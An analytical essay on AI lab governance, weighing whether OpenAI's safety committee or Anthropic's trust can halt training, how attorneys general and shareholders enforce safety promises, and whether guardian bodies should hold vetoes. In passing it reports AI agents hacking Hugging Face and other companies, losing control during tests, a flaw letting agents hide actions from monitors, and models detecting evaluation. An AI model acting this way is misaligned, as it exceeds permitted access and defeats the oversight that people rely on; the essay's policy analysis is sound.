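However, OpenAI and Anthropic differ from Meta in other ways that could explain why they announced pauses and Meta did not. Their founders set up guardian bodies because they thought the technology was dangerous, and people who believe that are also more likely to stop a run voluntarily. OpenAI had the most serious security failure of the year. Both companies also publish long accounts of their safety work, so a similar pause at Meta might have gone unannounced.

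Google is a second comparison because its AI laboratory has internal safety councils but no guardian body. In September it disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in a test the previous May. KTVU reported that the disclosure followed an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal. Google is not known to have paused training. That would fit if companies with guardian bodies are more careful, but it would fit equally well if Google saw the guessed passwords and exposed credentials as a minor problem with the test.

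Two companies in each group are too few to separate the effect of a guardian body from the character of the people who created it. A better test would be a company with a strong guardian body whose founders care little about safety, but no leading developer fits that description.

### Security, reputation and law

Security failures explain OpenAI's training pauses well. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials. Even a chief executive who cared only about profit would want to stop that. OpenAI's actions during the pauses also fit this explanation. It isolated its training environments, restricted their internet access and extended its monitoring, which it estimates takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

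Sam Altman gave a reason that went beyond security. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, he told TIME that the decision was not about a single incident, and that the company's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than expected. This was management's concern, and Altman did not attribute it to a committee.

OpenAI may also have halted training because its Safety and Security Committee can refuse a release, and training a model the committee was likely to reject would waste money. This could explain why the company singled out models "intended for deployment" in August. But it would not explain why OpenAI also stopped experimental runs and internal tool use, which the committee's release power does not clearly cover. A security problem would lead a company to stop all three.

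Anthropic's pretraining delay needs a different explanation, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company used the time to move dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow, and to build computing systems that would make its models harder to steal. These are real sacrifices. Amodei has long argued that such measures reduce the danger, and he also argues that they help the company. In his essay, he says he told new recruits to explain to the employers they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, so that other companies would copy those practices.

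Tech Trenches is more suspicious. No outsider saw the original November schedule or can check when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company kept releasing products through the autumn. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and it makes the October filing better evidence of the delay than the November essay.

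In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that its decisions are sometimes forced by circumstances that outsiders cannot easily see.

Legal pressure was growing while the companies paused. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, describes lawmakers stepping up work on a "kill switch" bill in August, just as OpenAI halted some internal work on Astra. The bill was not law, and existing law probably mattered little to the Astra slowdown, because the policy that California can enforce against OpenAI omits the promise to stop development at the critical level. The threat of new laws may still have influenced executives who wanted to look responsible. It explains Anthropic's delay less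 well, because the company's chief executive asked Congress for binding rules when he announced it.

### How much the silence proves

OpenAI's failure to mention its committee may be a sign that the committee had no part in the halts. How strong a sign depends on why the company would leave it out. Suppose the committee ordered either all six of the OpenAI halts in the table or none of them, and that both are equally likely at the start. Suppose also that OpenAI would omit the committee from an announcement 70% of the time even if the committee had given the order.

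If OpenAI decided afresh each time, six omissions in a row would have a probability of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. The chance that the committee ordered the halts would then fall from 50% to

0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 1) ≈ 11%.

But if OpenAI has a single policy, which is 70% likely to be silence, the six omissions count as one, and the chance falls only to 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or about 41%. This calculation is closer to the facts, because Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has treated its proceedings as confidential. The numbers are invented, but they show why repeated silence adds little evidence if the company is known to prefer saying nothing.

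### Records that could settle the question

The most useful evidence that a committee ordered a halt would be a dated request by management to continue, followed by a refusal, which committee minutes might contain. If the minutes instead show that the executives had already stopped the work before the committee met, then the executives either chose to stop on their own or expected the committee to refuse. Planning documents could help distinguish the two. An email from an OpenAI research manager proposing to shrink a run because the committee would never approve the result would suggest that they expected a refusal. A series of plans that never mentioned the committee would be evidence against that.

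Only testimony has produced any evidence so far of who ordered the halts, and nobody has questioned Kolter under oath about the events after May. Questioners could ask him whether he requested any of the later halts and whether any executive objected. At Anthropic, the equivalent witnesses are Narasimhan and Liddell, from the board's safety and risk committee. They would know whether Amodei presented the pretraining delay to them as a proposal or as a decision he had already made.

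OpenAI could answer some of this without a lawsuit if its annual report on its mission gave the date the committee learned of each halt. Reports from outside evaluators instead help show whether the safeguards work. On 22 October the research groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

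The decisions to restart may be better evidence of who had authority over training than the decisions to stop. In July and September everyone at OpenAI had an urgent reason to halt, so the committee and the executives probably agreed. By 28 August, and again by 1 October, the executives thought their safeguards were sufficient and wanted to resume. If the committee had control over training, both restarts would have needed its approval, or it could have held them back. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it asked the committee either time.

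## Who can enforce a company's promise to the public

If OpenAI's executives restarted a training run against the wishes of the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation could go to court or replace the company's directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and they might prefer to let the matter drop. The committee might also never object. In either case, the public would depend on someone outside the two boards to enforce the company's promise.

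### Charity law and the attorneys general

A charity has no owners who could sue its directors, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous to organise a lawsuit. American states therefore leave enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities under a statute that also covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so both states' attorneys general could act.

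Charitable assets must keep serving the charity's purpose, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025), California's Rob Bonta asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of its nonprofit. Delaware's Kathy Jennings hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to check the terms. Neither had to sue. OpenAI wanted to close the deal, and the threat of a challenge by two states was presumably enough to make it negotiate. The states had less leverage after the deal closed.

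If OpenAI breaks its memorandum of understanding with California, Attorney General Rob Bonta can take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum lists no penalties, so a judge would have to choose the remedy, most likely an order to comply. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The OpenAI Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. His consent to OpenAI's restructuring also depended on the accuracy of what the company had told him, and he reserved all his rights.

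The memorandum also requires senior company staff to be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. It does not require this of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, so he could go a year without hearing from its members. In an early example of how little separates the two organisations, a lawyer at OpenAI's operating company signed the memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf.

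Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. It would be hard to prove that the committee's reasons were commercial. The Foundation's directors owe it loyalty and care, but these duties don't require them to always be right. If committee members studied the tests and honestly judged a model safe, they probably did their duty even if the model later caused harm. The group therefore wants the attorneys general to require records, made at the time, of how the committee reached each important decision.

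The attorneys general may have a somewhat better argument than the committee for intervening in a training run. The committee's power over training depends on disputed wording, but the Foundation's directors owe their general duties in everything they do. An attorney general could argue that directors who knew of a dangerous run and did not try to stop it had neglected the mission.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit after Hugging Face

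Jennings and Bonta had warned OpenAI's board that they would use these powers. After deaths they linked to ChatGPT, they wrote in a letter quoted by MLex, a legal news service, that OpenAI's charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce it.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until the company could show that the testing was safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. California and Delaware did not sign. A guardian body with power over training might have ordered something similar, but a letter from prosecutors has no legal force by itself.

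California served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware also served one, a year after accepting the restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about both. It also alleges that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the Associated Press'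 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had been working constructively with Bonta's office.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim depends on OpenAI being controlled by a charity, so California could bring the same case against Meta or Google. Bonta may have preferred these laws because he can win without proving what the Foundation's directors knew or why they failed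 to act.

The suit could nonetheless lead a judge to forbid OpenAI to train or test certain models without specified safeguards, something the committee perhaps cannot do. The state objects to unsafe development, training and testing, and it asks for injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

California seeks a comparatively small penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count another way, such as by the number of customers misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct, which could cost far more. Any money the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect.

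Lawsuits are also slow. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, and California sued 118 days later. If an attorney general learned of the hypothetical March run on the day it began and took as long to sue, the case would start on 27 June, about four weeks after the training finished. An attorney general can ask a court for an emergency order but would need evidence that the run was dangerous. That evidence may be hard to get, since California was still complaining in November that it could not get information about incidents from the summer.

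The attorneys general are both elected and also face pressure. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, reported that a new political group linked to the AI industry had paid for a burst of ads in the Democratic primary for Delaware's attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a successor might be less willing.

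### Which shareholders may sue

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance the interests of the public with other interests, but it does not let members of the public sue to enforce that requirement. Under Section 365 of the state's General Corporation Law, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone harmed by an AI model could sue over the injury, but not because the directors had neglected the public benefit.

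Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and Section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $20 million, whichever is less.

For OpenAI, which has not yet listed, a 2% stake at a valuation of $1.25 trillion is $25 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, and few others could afford it. Anthropic's threshold would have been about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, but since its shares began trading on 19 November, a $20 million stake has been enough. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold, and many employees might too. Their equity averaged about $44 million each on NPR's figures, although stock they have not yet received would not count. The listing, which critics feared would expose Anthropic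 to investors, has therefore also made it easier for people inside the company who think it reckless to sue.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably cannot use this right to sue. Their Class T share has almost no economic value, so it would fall short of the $20 million threshold, and it is only one share among billions. To enforce the public purpose they are meant to protect, they would have to replace directors or find a shareholder with a large enough stake to sue.

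Winning a lawsuit against the directors is difficult. Section 365 treats directors as having met their duty if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgement could have made the same decision. Owning company stock does not by itself count as a conflict. If Anthropic's board read the safety staff's doubts about the March run, discussed them and approved the run by four votes to three, a court would almost certainly not overturn that decision. Directors would be at greater legal risk if they approved the run without reading anything, which gives them a reason to ask for the evidence.

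Investors can use the same right to argue that a board gave too little weight to profit. A board that cancelled a $2 billion project on weak evidence might face such a suit, though the court would show it the same deference. OpenAI's directors are better protected against such suits because they may consider only the mission on safety questions.

### Who enforces Anthropic's trust

The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees are supposed to restrain the conduct of both. When Morley and colleagues described the agreement in 2023, they did not give the required percentage or period.

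This arrangement makes more sense as a protection against trustees who go too far. The trust's purpose includes both the company's pursuit of profit and its mission, so the company could argue that trustees who replaced a director solely to stop a training run had ignored profit. The trustees might well win, but they would have to defend themselves in court during a three-month run.

Trustees who do too little are less likely to be challenged than trustees who do too much. If they left two board seats empty for years, management might welcome it, and most investors would have little reason to pay lawyers to make the trustees stricter. Members of the public could not sue either. The trust's designers used Delaware's statute for noncharitable purpose trusts, so Attorney General Jennings presumably does not represent its beneficiaries the way she represents OpenAI's.

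The trustees are better placed if Anthropic ignores them. They hold a share, and a shareholder may ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to decide who the lawful directors are. If Anthropic refused to seat a director they chose, the trustees could sue in their own name. Ben & Jerry's independent directors held no shares, and a judge ruled that they could not sue on the company's behalf. But the court would protect only the trustees' right to choose directors, because they have no right to forbid a training run.

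Anthropic is still subject to the laws that apply to every business. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from both OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The commission can act if a company misleads consumers about safety, but it does not decide whether the trustees have done their job.

### Elon Musk's lawsuit

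Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original promise as a private citizen. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and he sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" and unjustly enriched themselves by building a for-profit business on it. He accused Microsoft of aiding them. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring. OpenAI's board had itself tried to remove Altman in November 2023 and failed.

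In response to Musk's suit, OpenAI said that his donations had come with no commitment that it would remain a nonprofit, that he had wanted a for-profit company under his control, and that he was now trying to damage a competitor. MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta had declined to join the suit and in June 2025 refused to reconsider.

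On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He testified that he understood OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

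The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal as under way, but in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

Time limits on lawsuits make it hard to enforce a company's founding promise. OpenAI moved away from its nonprofit form in steps over several years. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, but waiting to see where the steps lead may mean losing the right to sue.

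A lawsuit can produce evidence even if it fails. The trial brought out hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as Kolter's testimony about his committee's two delays.

### The White House accord and the state AI laws

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would give boards more to do by calling for outside auditors and independent safety committees. Brockman signed it for OpenAI and Amodei for Anthropic, alongside Musk and the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Google, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The article describes the accord as a voluntary "statement of principles", so nobody can sue a company for failing to set up its committee.

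The accord might still have an indirect legal effect. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's public assurances about its safeguards. If a company announced that an independent committee was overseeing its models, but the committee never met, an attorney general could call the announcement misleading. A company that said nothing about its committee would be safer from such a claim.

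California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, and follow the framework. Under the law as passed in 2025, only the attorney general can sue over a violation, for up to $1 million each time. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including assessments of the danger of losing control of its models.

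The Californian law leaves the choice of governance to the company and does not require a guardian body or give one any powers. But if a company's framework said that a committee must approve certain training runs, and management started such a run without approval, the attorney general could sue over the breach. A guardian body that wants outside support could therefore ask management to put its approval rights in the published framework. Management could later revise the framework, but would have to publish and justify the change.

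The act also helps directors get information by requiring large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Under this rule, Anthropic's directors would receive the reports, but its trustees would not. At OpenAI, Kolter should see whatever reaches the company's board about safety. But a quarter is as long as the March run, so directors might not see a warning from its first week until the run had ended.

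New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise places its duties on the developer, not on a particular board or committee. An outside audit, which Illinois has also legislated for, could help a guardian body more directly by giving its members an account of the company's safeguards that management did not write. The auditor would have to report to them as well as to the executives.

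President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety, according to CBS News. Charity law and consumer protection law are probably harder to displace because they are older and apply to every industry. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom to ask for more regulation, supporting shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

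### How private these bodies are

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are not government officials, and no government tells them how to vote on a release. But the committee kept its authority through the company's restructuring because two attorneys general insisted on it. If the Foundation's directors will not defend the committee, only those two officials are in a position to do so on the public's behalf. The committee therefore depends partly on the state, though it lacks a regulator's staff and legal powers.

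Anthropic's Trust comes much closer to being a non-state authority. The company created it without any official demanding it, and its rules rest on a charter, a trust agreement and contracts. The state provides the courts, as it does for any contract. The drawback of this independence from government is that only the company and its large investors are entitled to enforce the trust agreement.

If voters in California and Delaware elected attorneys general with no interest in AI, OpenAI's committee would lose its only outside defenders, but Anthropic's trustees would not be weakened. If the trustees stopped using their power, an active attorney general could still sue Anthropic over a dangerous test or a false statement but could not force the trustees to act.

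## Whether a guardian body should hold the decision

OpenAI's committee relies partly on two state officials, and Anthropic's trustees answer mostly to one another. Neither body clearly has the power to forbid a training run, and people disagree about whether such a body should have it. The case for giving it that power has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Executives gain from building powerful models, so somebody else must be able to refuse.
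2. Governments lack the information, speed or will to do this now.
3. A guardian body can have access to what the company knows, the expertise to understand it, and no financial stake in the answer.
4. Therefore a guardian body should hold the power to refuse.

Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its trust contains the first two premises and much of the third. But the company did not draw the conclusion, since it gave the trustees a say over directors and no veto over models.

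### Executives with a stake in the answer

Some executives already restrain themselves. Dario Amodei held back models in 2026 even though this hurt Anthropic, and on 12 September he called on the industry to slow down. A company run by someone like him might not seem to need anyone else with the power to refuse to build a model.

Events over the next ten days give some reason for doubt. According to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was winning business customers. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports Anthropic's explanation that the call to slow down applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones.

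The explanation may be sincere, and one of the sources said the company was weighing the model's safety. But the people who decided which models the slowdown covered also had to reassure investors before a public offering. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Waiting is therefore expensive even when the executive is cautious, which is enough for the first premise to hold.

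### What governments lack

When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February, it wrote that government action on AI safety had been slow and that federal politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A critic could answer that governments move quickly when alarmed, citing the US directive that led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone in June 2026. Governments can also use the law to get information. California subpoenaed OpenAI for this purpose, though the state complained about what it received.

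Political will is the more serious shortage, and the companies may have contributed to it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of lobbying against strong regulation. If that is right, the company helped create the gap that its trust is supposed to fill. The gap would still exist, and nobody could pass a statute in time for a run that starts on 1 March. The premise supports giving a guardian body the power for now, but it gives no reason for it to keep that power once a competent public authority exists.

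### Access, expertise and no stake

In the filing for its public offering, Anthropic describes the Trust similarly, as an independent body whose members have no financial stake and know fields such as AI safety and national security. The earlier evidence about part-time members and a lack of staff shows how far a real body can fall short of the third premise. But a company could fix those faults by hiring people, so they are a weak argument against giving a guardian body the decision.

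A harder problem is that access cannot give members knowledge the company doesn't have. Anthropic's prospectus warns that models may recognise when staff are testing them, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, which staff may miss until after release. A trustee or government inspector who read every test report would share this ignorance. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the decision depends on how much doubt whoever makes it will tolerate, and someone who profits from the model will probably tolerate more than someone who doesn't.

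The law professors Fried and Reiter worry that members with no stake will refuse too often, since they also lose nothing by refusing. One remedy would be to let the body refuse only when a model crosses a written danger threshold. Anthropic tried to use such thresholds in its own policy and found them far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Written thresholds would therefore narrow a guardian body's discretion but not remove it.

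### Why Anthropic ended its pledge to pause

The conclusion also requires a fourth premise, that a refusal makes the public safer. A refusal might make the public less safe if a less careful company then trained the model. Anthropic found this objection strong enough to change its own policy.

From September 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the protections each one required to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include the promise to pause.

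Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could together. The old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever other developers did, but the public faces the combined risk from all of them. If one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

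Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

Another reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the old policy's later requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report that concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. A guardian body would face the same limit, because it can refuse a run but cannot provide the protection needed to make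 the run safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower cases. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. It promises no delay in the case its executives fear, where careless rivals are close behind. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept its appendix on competitors.

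### The Trust's say over the competition argument

In that middle case, Anthropic may want to rely on what it calls marginal risk. Suppose other companies' models already make 50 serious cyberattacks a year possible and a new Claude model would add two. The total danger is high, but the company could say that its contribution is small and that stopping would change little.

The chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy normally approve the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, then share them with the board and the Trust. But if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the February version of the policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the report explicitly. This requirement is the closest the trustees come to a veto over models, and it applies to arguments from marginal risk, the kind a company with rivals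 is least able to judge fairly.

The right is weaker than it looks. The board can change the policy without the trustees' consent, though it has to consult them first, as the February revision required. The reports deal mainly with models already in use, so a three-month training run could begin and end between two reports. The executives also write the first draft of the argument and judge whether marginal risk played a major role.

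Critics of the February change accept some of its reasoning. Tech Trenches grants that one company's pause might not make the world safer, but finds it worrying that sound reasoning was enough to end the promise. Anthropic made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion and dropped it in the month it raised money at a $380 billion valuation, though Tech Trenches does not claim that the valuation caused the change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable.

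This criticism helps the case for a guardian body. If management and its board can rewrite a promise, the promise will probably last only as long as it is easy to keep. An outside body whose consent the company needed might have agreed with Kaplan, but it could at least have asked for stronger evidence that rivals were careless, or for a fixed-length pause instead of none.

### Slowing down together

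The usual answer to a collective action problem is an agreement. In June 2026 Anthropic's policy lead, Marina Favaro, and its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They compared this with nuclear arms treaties but thought it harder to verify, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. They also warned, 杨 reports in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*, that a party that continued while others paused might take the lead. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the proposal depended on global peers agreeing and on somebody being able to enforce the agreement. *Akash's Shortform* reports that Anthropic committed to research on verification.

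Amodei's September essay asked that outside evaluators get the same access to models as employees, that the United States regulate frontier models, and that until it does, the laboratories cooperate voluntarily under a legal waiver from the government (Hindustan Times, *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). The waiver is presumably necessary because competition law restricts agreements among rivals. Anthropic offered evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

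The prospectus similarly warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. Mowshowitz reads it as also claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model to protect it better against theft. The company will thus sometimes slow down alone, but it will not commit to doing so.

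When a promise is conditional, someone has to decide whether its conditions hold. Anthropic's executives have an incentive to conclude that their lead is small and that their rivals are careless, because either finding would let them continue. A guardian body could make that judgement instead. This is a narrower task than deciding whether each model is good for humanity, and much of the evidence would come from outside the company.

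Guardian bodies at several companies might also reassure one another. Suppose OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees would each refuse a type of run if they were sure the other would too. Both runs could then go ahead while each body waited for the other. A public commitment by one body might lead both to refuse, provided the other believed that the first company's management would obey its guardian body. Members of both bodies would presumably need the same legal waiver before they negotiated.

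### What a lone refusal can still do

Even without an agreement, a company that halts gains some time, depending on how far ahead it is. TechCentral.ie cites an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download trail the leading paid ones by about four months on average, and notes that no laboratory selling paid models has kept the lead for long. A single company can therefore gain weeks or a few months. That is enough time for software makers to repair flaws the model was likely to find, if someone warns them, but too short for most legislation.

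A refusal may also give people outside the company evidence of the danger. When a company gives up revenue because of a risk, critics will find it harder to call its warnings marketing. According to Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, the slowdown pledges of September 2026 alerted more people beyond Silicon Valley and Washington to the risks. Under its old policy, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty about the tests made the case weak. A secret refusal would give outsiders no evidence, and the public still does not know which two releases OpenAI's committee delayed.

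Finally, a company that halts avoids the harm its own model would have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, and carelessness at another laboratory would not have excused that. If a careful company builds a dangerous system, the public will often have to live with it as well as with any that a worse company builds. People at careful companies sometimes overlook this when they reason that someone worse will build a dangerous system if they don't, though they may be right about that.

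### The same model, three months later

Suppose Anthropic's trustees had a veto and used it to block the March run, and management complied. On 1 June a rival begins an equivalent run, and its model is ready at the end of August, three months after Anthropic's would have been. Investors complain that the company lost its lead and the veto protected nobody.

The February policy would probably have let Anthropic go ahead, since a rival three months behind likely counts as one that will "soon" have the model. The trustees therefore refused in a case where the company itself does not promise to delay. Whether they were right depends on what would have happened if they had agreed.

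Some invented numbers help to separate the cases. Suppose Anthropic's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 4% chance, because its safeguards are worse. Suppose also that the rival would have trained its model anyway and that the two dangers are independent. If Anthropic goes ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.98 × 0.96) ≈ 5.9%.

If the trustees refuse, the risk is 4%, about a third lower than if they approve, even though the rival's model arrives on schedule. If people use the three months to prepare, and this lowers the risk from the rival's model to 3%, the refusal cuts the risk by about half.

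Anthropic could reply that its place at the frontier makes other companies' models safer, through its research and its example. For the two choices to be equal, its presence would have to cut the rival's risk from 4% to about 2%, which is a lot to expect from one more model. Anthropic has said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times. The figure is not conclusive, since safety research may need few chips and depend mainly on access to a strong model, but it does not suggest an effect that large.

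The result reverses if only the first model matters. This would be the case if the run produced a system able to improve itself so quickly that its owner stayed ahead permanently. Anthropic's run would then carry a 2% risk and make the rival's irrelevant, while a refusal would leave the public with the rival's 4% risk, twice as much. A refusal would also double the risk if Anthropic's engineers moved to the rival in protest, as OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft in 2023, and the rival could not have trained the model without them.

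So far the laboratories have kept overtaking one another, which suggests that a three-month lead matters little and that the first calculation is closer to the truth. But the dangers that Amodei and Clark fear most come from AI that builds better AI, and a short lead in that kind of AI might be decisive. The competition objection is therefore weak against a refusal to train a model that could carry out cyberattacks, and much stronger against a refusal to train one that could take over AI research.

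Even the second calculation depends on Anthropic being the safer company. If the figure were 4% for both companies, the refusal would not make the public less safe. Every laboratory can believe it is the careful one, and its executives are poor judges of whether it is. A trustee with no shares would be a somewhat better judge, though one the founders helped choose may well share their opinion of the company.

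### A few unelected people

Even if the trustees get the calculation right, the public could object that nobody elected them. Four or five people would decide whether a technology that affects everyone goes ahead, and they might never publish their reasons. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, a Reuters analysis in The Business Times, finds a similar tension in Anthropic's offering, in which the company asks everyone to trust its leadership while concentrating control of the company. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, has made a related complaint about the founders.

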